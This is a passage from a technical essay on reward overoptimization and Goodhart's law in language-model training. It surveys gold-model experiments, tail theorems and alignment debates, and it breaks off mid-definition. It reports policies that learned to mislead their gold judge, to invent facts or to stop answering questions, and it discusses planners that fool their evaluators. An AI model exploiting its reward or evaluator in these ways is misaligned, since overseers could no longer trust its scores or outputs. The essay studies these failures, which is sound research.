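B can be negative even when the proxy predicts the goal as well at high scores as at other scores. Suppose the goal rises by 0.5 on average for each standard deviation of the proxy, at every score, and the proxy scores have a skewness of −0.75, so the low scores are more spread out than the high ones. Choi and colleagues' formulas then give A = 0.71 and B = −0.125. Fitting this curve and extrapolating it would predict a peak at K = 8, but the goal would never peak, because putting more weight on high scores always raises it in this example.

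A downward bend is therefore not enough to show extremal Goodhart. However, Choi and colleagues' theorem describes only the beginning of the curve. They tested it up to K = 0.10, and choosing the better of two replies already gives a K of 0.19. The theorem does not explain why Gao and colleagues' formula still fitted at K = 10.

An experiment that removes the suspected cause is better evidence. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a training method that keeps a policy close to outputs the original policy would plausibly produce. With this method, proxy and gold scores rose together, while most of the standard methods still led to overoptimization. This is expected if the fall in gold score comes from outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues are probably right that extremal Goodhart causes most of the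 fall, but their fit does not separate the effect of noise from that of unfamiliar outputs.

### How the peak depends on data

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data, from 600 comparisons up. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses and found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score.

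This peak gain grew roughly in proportion to the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve of this form accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peaks and a curve based on log M accounted for 99.0 per cent, so we can't distinguish the two from those results. Curves based on √M and M accounted for only 80 and 57 per cent. With the two larger proxies and no noise in the labels, the square root of log M predicted the results significantly better than log M.

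The returns diminish very quickly. √ln M rises from 2.5 to 3.6 as M goes from 600 to 300,000. Another increase of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern by treating optimization as a choice among random draws:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only some share p of these will be relevant to a given prompt.
2. The data contain no information about the quality of any other response, so the most anyone can do is pick the best of about 2pM.
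3. If gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of that many is on average at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.
4. A policy with a given K can gain at most σ√(2K), however much data there is.

The gain cannot exceed the smaller of the two limits. The paper therefore advises developers to increase K in step with log(pM), because a lower K wastes data and a higher one risks overoptimization. If one response in a thousand is relevant and M is 300,000, the two limits are equal at K = 6.4, which corresponds to an n of about 1,600. Doubling the data raises this K by about 0.7, which roughly doubles n.

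The advice is less well tested than the curve, because it depends on where the peak falls and the fits concern only how high it is. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, and the proofs do not determine a constant factor. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts grew from 2 to 1,000 as M grew, and some of the benefit may have come from the greater variety. The theory assumes normally distributed gold scores, which was not exactly true here, but the curve still fitted. It also fitted well when a third of the labels were wrong. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human labels and with trained policies to future work.

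### Repeating the rise and fall

Other groups have reproduced the basic curve with different models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Optimizing a single proxy still led to overoptimization, but when they used the lowest score from five proxies, the gold score did not fall under best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500.

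Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a much larger gold model, with about 120 billion parameters. Their proxies were language models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained to score each reply from 0 to 9. When these proxies gave scores without writing out any reasoning, most policies eventually earned close to the full 9 points from their proxy, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies delayed the fall and raised the peak, as Gao and colleagues had found, but neither a larger proxy nor a penalty on K prevented the fall.

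*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used creative writing as its task. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories. Proxies of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters chose the better of two stories, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the chosen one. Raychev and colleagues reported the gold model's scores as Elo ratings, as in chess. A policy of 4 billion parameters kept benefiting from larger proxies, even ones larger than itself.

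Proxies that wrote out their reasoning before answering agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human stories than proxies that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained against the proxy that answered immediately reached the higher peak rating. Choosing a proxy by its accuracy on the human stories would therefore usually have meant choosing the worse one to optimize.

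These experiments also complicate the finding that policy size hardly matters. With a reasoning proxy of 4 billion parameters, the largest policy's gold rating peaked around step 130 of about 460. A policy half its size peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end. Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, while Gao and colleagues measured K, so both findings could be true if the larger policy moved further with each step.

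### Experiments with little or no fall

Some gold scores do not fall at all. Two of the best six configurations in Raychev and colleagues' study had their highest rating at the last recorded step. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as best-of-n or a similar method selects more strongly. The reward may rise or fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A curve that is still rising when the experiment ends could therefore peak and then fall in a longer run.

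In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters by reinforcement learning with a penalty on K. The gold score was the average of two gold models from different families, each with 8 billion parameters. The proxy score rose steadily, while the gold score levelled off and then fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations. They attribute the plateau to the penalty. The gold score fell further in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty.

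The proxies were still poor guides to the gold score. By the end of training, 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. In one run, the share had been only 7 per cent at step 50. Checking only for a fall in gold score would have missed this problem.

Wang and colleagues also asked the trained policies a kind of question that was rare among the prompts used for the gold curve. Policies trained against one proxy invented details about non-existent laws, towns or studies 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Policies trained against the other mostly stopped answering factual questions and explained how to look up the answer instead. In the worst case, a policy's accuracy on plain factual questions fell from 35 to 2 per cent.

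The gold models could detect at least some factual errors, since they gave much lower scores to answers that repeated a wrong suggestion from the user. The average gold score stayed level partly because the ordinary prompts gave the policies few chances to make such errors. A flat curve therefore supports a proxy only for the kinds of prompts used in the experiment.

More data made the proxies harder to exploit here as well. At n = 64, the unmatched share of the proxy gain fell from 42 per cent with 5,000 comparisons to 25 per cent with 20,000 and 17 per cent with 80,000.

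### The gold model's own errors

The gold model is itself a proxy for what people want, so any error it shares with the proxy being tested counts as success. In the riddle about holes and water, Gao and colleagues' gold model scored the sentence about potholes higher than "A sponge". The search had therefore found a better answer by the experiment's standard, although most people would call it wrong.

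Liu and colleagues found an extreme case. When their proxies reasoned before scoring, the gold score kept rising until the end of training, but the best-scoring policy no longer did what users asked. It had learned to write text that misled the gold model into giving high scores, and it did so in all 100 outputs that the researchers checked. The same policy won about 90 per cent of its comparisons with a baseline model on a public creative-writing benchmark judged by another OpenAI model. Warning the gold model about the trick in its instructions did not help.

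The proxies probably picked up this weakness from the gold model, because Liu and colleagues had trained them on its written reasoning. When they used reasoning proxies trained only on the gold model's scores, the gold score rose and then fell as usual. A proxy that imitates the gold model more closely can therefore make the curve look better while the outputs get worse.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a policy exploits a proxy more easily when both come from the same family of language models. They gave all the proxies the same preference data. A proxy scored outputs from its own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high. However, optimized policies did not exploit related proxies any more than unrelated ones. This is reassuring about using a policy and proxy from the same family, but it does not cover errors that proxies learn from the gold model's labels, which were the same for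 every proxy.

The design also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Human labellers would have rewarded this behaviour, so a gold model that copied their labels perfectly would have rewarded it too. OpenAI sets the same problem aside in its mathematical account of best-of-n.

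These errors usually make a proxy look better than it is, but they can also make it look worse. Optimized outputs may be as far from the gold model's training data as from the proxy's, and the gold model could give a low score to a strange reply that people would like. The gold score may therefore peak later or earlier than people's actual liking for the outputs.

A different judge can check a gold model's ranking of optimized outputs if it sees enough of them. Raychev and colleagues used another, larger model to compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of proxy. It chose the story from the policy trained with the proxy that answered immediately in 42 of 80 cases, or 52.5 per cent. The uncertainty range was about 42 to 63 per cent, so the check neither confirmed nor refuted the gold model's ranking. Distinguishing a true rate of 52.5 per cent from an even split would take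 about 1,500 comparisons.

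## How to read the relation between proxy and goal at high scores

After a search, an experimenter has a list of outputs with a proxy score U and a judge's value V for each. As U rises, the average of V can follow three patterns:

- V keeps rising, but by less than U promised.
- V rises at first and then returns to its starting level, the average for ordinary outputs.
- V falls below its starting level.

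Optimizing the proxy is worse than doing nothing only if the goal value V falls below its starting level. If V returns to that level, the effort was wasted, and stopping near V's peak would have been better. If V keeps rising, the highest-scoring output is still the best choice. These three patterns can't be distinguished by the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers, which many people use to check a proxy.

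### Why the correlation shrinks among top scorers

Suppose U and V are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, and each is measured in standard deviations from its mean. Average V then rises by 0.8 for each one-unit increase in U, however high U gets.

| Outcomes included | Correlation of U and V | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0 |
| Top 10 per cent by U | 0.48 | 1.40 |
| Top 1 per cent by U | 0.38 | 2.13 |
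| Top 0.01 per cent by U | 0.29 | 3.17 |

Stricter selection gives better outcomes every time, but someone who saw only the correlations would think the proxy was failing. Statisticians call this range restriction. The top 1 per cent have very similar scores, with a standard deviation of 0.31 instead of 1. But V still varies by 0.6 among outcomes with the same score, which hides most of the effect of U. For the same reason, a coach can learn little from height about which professional basketball centre is best.

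El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify proxies by this correlation. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation among the top scorers approaches zero and strong if it becomes negative. The normal example therefore fits the weak law. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, renamed such cases benign because the goal rises without limit even as the correlation disappears.

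It is better to plot the average of V at each level of U. The experimenter ranks the replies to each prompt by U, then averages V over all prompts at each rank. Ranking within prompts matters because a proxy may give higher scores to every reply on some prompts. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this curve determines the result of best-of-n for every n. The result can get worse as n grows only if the curve falls somewhere, and when plotted against n, it never has more peaks and troughs than the curve.

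### Normal errors and heavy-tailed errors

If U and V are jointly normal with averages of zero, the curve is a straight line:

E[V | U = u] = u × Cov(U, V) / Var(U).

When the error X is independent of V, the slope is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), which is one half if the two variances are equal. Majka and El-Mhamdi also cover errors that depend on the goal, for which the slope is

(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2Cov(V, X)).

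The numerator of this fraction is the covariance of U and V. So if proxy and goal are jointly normal and have any positive correlation, average V rises without limit as the proxy score increases.

Other errors can behave very differently. In the next table, V is standard normal, and the error follows either a standard normal distribution or Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The t-distribution is also bell-shaped, but it produces extreme values far more often.

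| U | Average V with normal error | Average V with Student error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

V comes back down because of the shape of the Student error's distribution, not because of its variance of 3. A normal error with the same variance would give an average V of 2.5 at U = 10 and 5 at U = 20.

The relation between proxy and goal at high scores depends on the most likely way to reach such a score. If V and the error are both normal, a V of 5 and an error of 5 are much more likely to occur together than a V of 0 and an error of 10, because normal probabilities fall faster and faster with distance from the mean. If the error instead follows the Student distribution, an error of 10 is only moderately rare, so a score of 10 nearly always means an ordinary V and a huge error. A score of at least 10 also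 turns up about once in 900 draws with the Student error, compared with about once in 1.3 trillion with the standard normal error.

Gui and colleagues give a formula for how average V falls back toward its ordinary average as the score U rises. If the error is independent of V and follows a Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, average V at a high score exceeds its ordinary average by roughly (ν + 1) × Var(V) / U. With ν = 3 and Var(V) = 1, the excess is 0.4 at U = 10 and 0.2 at U = 20, close to the exact values in the table.

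A third case lies between the two. If V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed with an average of 0.1, average V is 0.90 at every score above 1, so selecting for still higher scores neither helps nor harms. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this kind of example to illustrate the weak law.

For errors with heavy, power-law tails, like those of Student's t-distribution, they warn against selecting too small a share of candidates. As a rule of thumb, they set the minimum share at √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. That is 48 per cent for a correlation of 0.9 and 14 per cent for 0.99. But this rule assumes a bounded goal. When they gave the goal a power-law tail as well, the downturn in one example began only around the top one in four million candidates.

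### The theorems about tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of these results. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

e^(ax) × P(X > x) → ∞ for every a > 0.

Two of their theorems treat optimization as keeping only outcomes with U of at least t, and both assume that X and V are independent. The first says that

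E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

if the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter. More exactly, X must be subexponential, which means roughly that when two draws have a very large sum, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. And t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) must approach zero for some p above 1.

The second theorem says that

E[V | U ≥ t] → ∞

if the error is light enough and V has a finite average but no upper limit. "Light enough" means that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches zero, so that each further unit of error becomes ever harder to get. Normal errors satisfy this condition.

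Kwa and colleagues also study training with a penalty on K. If the original policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average score above M and a K below ε. This result holds without assuming independence.

For example, suppose U follows Student's distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, so a score above 1,000 has about one chance in 900 million. A policy that raises this chance to one in 1,000, and otherwise behaves as before, gains 1.5 in average score, because such scores average about 1,500. Its K is only 0.013. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in a million also gains 1.5, with a K of about 0.00003. Since the policy behaves as before almost all the time, a light-tailed goal hardly changes. If U were standard normal, the same gain would require a K of at least 1.1.

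For light-tailed scores, by contrast, a limit on K also limits the average score. If V and X are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the best policy's average V grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

The heavy-tailed result shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that K and the score would both grow during training. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a class of tails called sub-Weibull, because the score it reaches grows only as a power of log n. That class includes some heavy tails, but not those of Student's t-distribution.

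Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where V returns to its starting level. "Catastrophic" overstates the result, since V ends no lower than it began. Still, a developer who trained a chatbot to be helpful and got one no more helpful than the original would have failed.

### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which theorem might apply in practice. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores for random strings were roughly normally distributed, and so were the larger model's scores for the chat model's texts. One outlier made the larger model's scores for random strings harder to interpret.

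Sampling gives little information about very rare outputs, so they also searched for token strings with high scores. The best string they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would require a K of 13.35, about the same as best-of-n with 1.7 million replies. Using it that often would raise the average score by less than 0.03. If the score were heavy-tailed, much larger gains should be possible at that K.

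This is fair but limited evidence of light tails in those two models. The search covered very few of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Also, the measurements are of U, whereas the theorems about V concern X. U could be light-tailed while V and X are both heavy-tailed, if they cancel out, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

Anyone who compares such measurements should check what "heavy" means in each paper. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), for example, estimates the tail of the proxy score separately for each prompt. Its scores have an upper limit, so a heavy tail means that many replies score close to that limit.

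### How light-tailed errors can still do harm

Light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal cannot explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, because features that mistakenly raise the proxy score may also make a reply worse. They also mention that a stronger search might find heavy tails after all, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the two they measured.

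They give an example of how much the result depends on the error being independent of V. Let V be standard normal. If V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a variance of 4. Otherwise there is no error. If the error had a variance of 4 everywhere, the average V would be 2 at U = 10 and would keep rising with U. In the example, an outcome with no error can score 10 only if V is itself 10, which is far rarer than an ordinary V with an error of about 9. Nearly all very high scores therefore come from outcomes with V below 1, so making the proxy perfectly accurate for the best outcomes has made its highest scores less useful.

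Kwa and colleagues state that average V approaches 0 in this example, but the correct limit is 1. Between −1 and 1, a higher V needs a smaller error to reach the same score, so V is more likely to be close to 1 when the score is high. Average V is 0.56 at U = 10 and 0.77 at U = 20. The example still shows that light-tailed errors can stop V from rising without limit, but not that V returns to its starting value.

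A different kind of dependence can push V below its starting value. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) consider questions with right and wrong answers in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. If both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, and right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy under best-of-n rises and then falls as n grows.

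Suppose half of a model's answers are right. The right answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The proxy scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 73 per cent of the time. Among answers that score about 2.4, 73 per cent are right. The share falls to 62 per cent at a score of 4, 42 per cent at 5 and 17 per cent at 6. Only about one answer in 22,000 scores above 5, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal this decline.

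Yano and colleagues estimate the n at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one as

exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. This gives about 260 here. The formula is only a rough guide, because it approximates how the highest of many normal draws grows. A more exact calculation puts the crossing at about 2,300 answers of each kind. The estimate is also very sensitive to the spreads. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.2 instead of 1.3, the formula would give about 270,000.

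Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for a bounded goal and normally distributed errors whose spread depends on V. If the spread is widest at one value of V, the highest scores come almost entirely from outcomes near that value. If that value is low, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking at random. In one simulation, V fell by 1.94 standard deviations from its peak and ended below random selection. In another failing case, the proxy still ranked pairs correctly 83 per cent of the time.

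They also looked for the problem in public data, with 13 reward models and five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of replies by proxy score was at least as accurate as the average reply. The six exceptions all came from the same programming task. For one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at n = 2, then fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. For three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start, and at n = 32 accuracy was 8 to 17 points lower than for a single random reply.

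Heavy-tailed errors that depend on the goal can do even more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of V, but its tail is heavier when V is worse. Optimization then drives V down without limit. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, V is never negative and averages 1, and the worst outcomes tend to have the largest errors. In one version, the overall correlation between U and V is 0.65, which is respectable for a proxy, but V averages about one millionth among outcomes with U above 100.

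El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The proxy underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The highest goal value of any version was 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score had a goal value of only 986. The 986 is a single outcome rather than an average, so it can't establish the shape of the curve, but someone using the proxy would have picked that version.

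Maier and colleagues argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error's tail is unlikely to be lighter than the goal's. They are right that nobody can know the error's tail in advance, but its weight alone does not determine whether the strong form holds. If a heavy-tailed error is independent of the goal, high proxy scores only return the goal's value, V, to its average. A normal error can take V below its average if the error's spread is widest for bad outcomes.

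The names in this literature are a trap of their own, because "weak" and "strong" have changed meaning between papers.

| Average V as U rises | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Kwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises without limit, but by less than U | Weak | Benign | No special name |
| Levels off below the best possible value | Weak | Weak | No special name |
| Rises, then returns to its start | Strong | Weak | Catastrophic |
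| Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong | No special name |

### Accuracy among the best responses

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that overoptimization comes mainly from errors about the best responses. In the paper's model, the proxy gives the same set of scores as the goal but may give them to the wrong responses. The model also takes V to be a response's percentile among the original policy's responses, and has training make a response with score u more likely in proportion to e^(u/β). A smaller β means stronger optimization. K then depends only on β, so different proxies are easy to compare.

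Their formula gives these average percentiles for three proxies, starting from 50:

| Proxy | K = 1.3 | K = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for all responses | 90 | 99 |
| Top tenth in reverse order | 89 | 91 |
| Bottom nine tenths in reverse order | 64 | 99 |

When optimization is weak, a proxy's mistakes about the bottom nine tenths of responses do a lot of harm, and its mistakes about the top tenth hardly matter. Stronger optimization reverses this. If the proxy ranks the top tenth in reverse order, V peaks at about the 93rd percentile and then falls towards the 90th, which is still far above where it started. The model also leaves out ordinary noise, because it gives equally good responses the same score.

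Zhang, Wang and colleagues then measured the accuracy of rubrics that a language model wrote for each prompt. They checked how often scoring with the rubrics ranked a pair of responses in the same order as GPT-4.1, which stood in for the goal. The rankings matched for 66 to 70 per cent of pairs from a weaker model, depending on how the researchers had refined the rubrics, but for only 40 to 49 per cent of pairs from a stronger model.

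The researchers counted ties as wrong, and two good responses often meet the same criteria, so a figure below 50 per cent doesn't necessarily mean the proxy is worse than guessing. A proxy that can't separate good responses makes V level off rather than fall. Range restriction probably also explains part of the gap. In the normal example with a correlation of 0.8, the higher-scoring of two random outcomes is the better one 80 per cent of the time. Within the top 1 per cent by U, this drops to about 60 per cent, even though the proxy is harmless.

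The training results therefore matter more. In long training runs on health and finance questions, the performance of policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then fell quickly, both in comparisons with another model and on separate benchmarks. Refining the rubrics by comparing several excellent and varied responses delayed the decline until late in training. In the standard runs, it also raised the win rate on health questions from 21.7 to 34.4 per cent.

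This supports the advice to test a proxy on its best responses, but accuracy on those responses can't be the whole explanation. Rubrics refined with excellent but less varied responses were slightly more accurate on the stronger model's pairs than rubrics refined with more varied ones (49.2 against 47.9 per cent), but led to slightly worse policies.

### How many high scores are enough

Few outputs lie in the part of the curve that matters most. The top 1 per cent of 1,000 replies is only ten replies. If the judge marks each one right or wrong and about half are right, the 95 per cent interval around their average is roughly 31 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points either way takes nearly 400 replies, so the experimenter would have to draw almost 40,000 to get enough from the top 1 per cent, or almost 400,000 for the top 0.1 per cent. Replies to the same prompt tend to succeed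 or fail together, so even more are needed, and error bars should come from resampling whole prompts instead of single replies.

A small sample can also miss a rare flaw. Gui and colleagues prove that changing only the top share δ of the curve changes the result of best-of-n by at most nδ times the range of V. So a flaw confined to the top 1 in 10,000 barely changes the result until n is in the thousands.

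Chance can also create a downturn. If an experimenter measures V at many values of n and picks the highest V, luck will have helped make it the highest, so later values will tend to look worse. Gui and colleagues simulated an error distribution for which a true downturn is impossible, with 20,000 sets of candidates in each of six settings. Five of the six curves still had a small false peak.

They therefore use simultaneous 95 per cent intervals, which are wide enough to allow for all the values of n at once. They accept a downturn only if the whole interval for the drop, from the peak to the largest n, is above zero. They applied this rule to two reward models that scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. In these four cases they had altered what the reward model could see of the question:

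| Reward model and input | Peak n | Drop by n = 256, in points | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, answer alone | 4 | 6.0 | 3.2 to 8.8 |
| Tulu, masked question | 96 | 0.8 | −0.7 to 2.3 |
| Tulu, shuffled question | 16 | 1.0 | −1.4 to 3.4 |
| Skywork, shuffled question | 8 | 2.3 | −0.3 to 4.8 |

Only the first drop passes. The Skywork result does not show that the proxy is safe, because even 128,000 answers were too few to rule out a drop of nearly 5 points.

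Even when the data support a drop from the peak, showing that V has fallen below its starting value takes a separate comparison with ordinary outputs. In the first case in the table, the top 1 per cent of answers by proxy score were 3.1 points less accurate than the average answer. An experimenter should check that the interval for this difference also excludes zero before calling the proxy harmful at that level.

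## Does a maximum that no system reaches count against a proxy?

A proxy's absolute maximum is usually far beyond what current searches reach. For example, no existing AI could cover a galaxy in smiling faces. Writers on alignment disagree about whether a bad maximum matters if no existing system could bring it about.

### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky thinks a proxy's maximum matters a great deal, even if no system reaches it. He proposes asking what an AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would do something terrible, only ignorance or weakness has kept it harmless, and its programmers should have written a different program.

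He compares such an AI to a faulty rocket. Suppose NASA's engineers found a bug that would crash their code and blow up the engines whenever four planets lined up in a certain way. They would fix it even if the next alignment were a century away, since code that fails in one odd case is probably handling some more general case wrongly.

The comparison makes the AI look safer than it is. Planets don't line up because of anything a rocket does, but an optimizer moves towards whatever scores highest, so an outcome that random sampling would almost never produce can become the usual one. The comparison also sets a harder standard for the AI than for the rocket, since engineers know how to fix a crash but nobody knows how to write a proxy for human preferences that is good at its maximum. Engineers also accept some limits. Every bridge would collapse under enough weight, so they work out what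 it can bear and keep heavier lorries off it, which works because people know what lorries weigh. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can be as confident about the most an advanced AI could do, or about how quickly it could become more capable.

The omnipotence test applies to a whole design, so a design can pass even if its proxy has a terrible maximum. A design fails if it relies on programmers to notice sudden gains in an AI's power and pause it, because it assumes that no gain will come faster than they can react. Yudkowsky would have the AI detect new capabilities itself and pause until a programmer approves their use. A design could also pass by restricting the AI to kinds of plans that people have already approved, so that gaining many new options makes no difference. Yudkowsky does allow a second line of defence that relies on guesses about the AI's limits, such as a metal enclosure that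 blocks radio signals, as long as the first line doesn't depend on those guesses.

### What training on a reward produces

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that designers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize, because training on an objective doesn't produce a system that maximizes it. In the kind of reinforcement learning he had in mind, the algorithm changes the network to make the computations that led to a reward more likely. The network need not represent the reward, let alone optimize for it.

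Suppose that developers reward a robot for picking up litter, and that it comes to care about picking up litter. Later it learns of a button that delivers the reward directly. Pressing the button would train it to want more button presses, and it would then pick up less litter, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. The highest possible reward lies with the button, but this robot will never seek it. People are a similar case, in Turner's view. If they simply maximized the reward signals in their brains, they would cross the world to take cocaine. (One commenter pointed out that some people do.)

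Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a system with a good understanding of the world could follow the rule "do whatever I expect to lead to reward". Wherever reward and the task diverge, this rule gets more reward than "try to complete the task", so training should favour it over time. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like learning bears on AI safety, took a middle position, that a trained agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. An agent doesn't try everything during training, just as a sensible person doesn't drop an anvil on their own head to find out how it feels. If reward and the task coincide in its first experiences, it may come to want the task, the reward or both, and by then it may be capable enough to avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Christiano answered that gaps in exploration would produce an agent that wants only the task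 if the two never diverged in practice, which is a very strong condition.

The essayist Gwern criticized drawing conclusions about a trained system from its training algorithm. He described a game with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it even if the reward moves to the right one. A network that receives its own history of rewards switches levers after perhaps five failures, without further training. The same kind of training algorithm, which has no model of the game, has produced a network that tracks where the reward is.

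Gwern's example refutes the general claim that such training cannot produce a reward-seeking system. It doesn't show that the system would look for strange ways to get reward, since the game has only two levers and the better one is harmless. Turner later said that he should have limited his argument to algorithms of this kind, and Gwern's reply applies even to that narrower argument.

However, the maximum test doesn't require the trained system to have goals. In best-of-n, ordinary code picks the reply with the highest score, and the model that wrote the replies may not be aiming for a high score. Developers also choose training methods partly by how much reward the resulting systems get. Turner's argument is a good reason not to predict a system's behaviour by imagining the maximum of its reward. But in the gold-standard experiments, the gold score fell as training raised the proxy score,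 whatever goals the policies had.

### Searching every plan for the best score

Turner has a second argument, about AI systems that do search for the highest score. Suppose an AI considers every possible plan, asks an evaluator how many diamonds each plan would produce, and carries out the plan with the highest answer. The evaluator is a group of people who can think about each plan for 5,000 years. At least one plan will have a description that confuses or manipulates these people into stopping early and writing down an enormous number. The AI will choose that plan, or one like it.

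Some plans will fool the evaluator mainly because there are so many plans. If a plan has 20 steps and each step has 10 options, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. If only one in a quadrillion fools the evaluator, 100,000 plans still do. Turner says he usually considers about three plans, and the chance that any of three random plans would fool the evaluator is negligible.

Turner concludes that the fault lies in the design pattern. An AI that wants high evaluations has a reason to look for the evaluator's errors, while an AI that wants diamonds has a reason to avoid errors in its own judgement, because a plan it wrongly rates highly won't get it more diamonds. On this view, any imperfect evaluator would have a bad maximum, so finding one doesn't show that an evaluator is unusually poor.

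One critic suggested that the evaluators could spend the first 4,999 years improving themselves and, if they were still unsure, return an error instead of reading the plan. Turner answered that this helps only if the procedure is perfectly robust, because the search will find any exception. Another reader agreed with Turner and added that a sensible planner would evaluate its methods as well as its plans. It would reject "list every plan and take the top score" because it would see that this method leads to a plan that fools the evaluator.

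A more serious objection is that planning is useful. If searching for high-scoring plans makes AI systems more capable, somebody will build systems that do it, and those who refuse will need another way to get the benefits. One critic thought an AI that didn't maximize would lose a fair fight against one that did. Turner thought the opposite, because a maximizer wastes effort defending its evaluator against its own search.

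The same critic asked whether a planner that rules out most plans is still maximizing over the rest. People consider few plans, but they still fall for scams and join cults. Turner agreed that these examples made dangerous ideas seem more common than he had thought. He still held that a planner that knows about the danger will avoid it, whereas one that aims for high evaluations will steer towards it.

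Others disagreed about whether uncertainty removes the problem. One argued that a practical planner's estimates are too rough for it to always take the top plan, so it would choose at random while favouring higher scores. But this changes little when one score is far above the others. If the probability of choosing a plan is proportional to e raised to its score, and one plan scores 10 points more than its only rival, the planner picks that plan 99.995 per cent of the time.

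Turner's and Yudkowsky's views are closer than they first appear. Yudkowsky's omnipotence test counts it as a bug if an AI searches for a way to do harm, even if the search is bound to fail, and Turner objects to building a system that searches for its evaluator's mistakes. They differ over what to examine, and a designer who accepts Turner's argument would ask how a system chooses plans before asking what its proxy scores highest. But Turner has not shown how to make an AI want diamonds, and as long as developers train and select systems by score, they need to know what the scores reward.

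### A standard that nearly every proxy fails

If every imperfect evaluator has a bad maximum, a test that looks for one may condemn nearly everything. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved a result that seems to support this objection. They call a proxy and a goal hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

U(π) < U(π′) and V(π) > V(π′),

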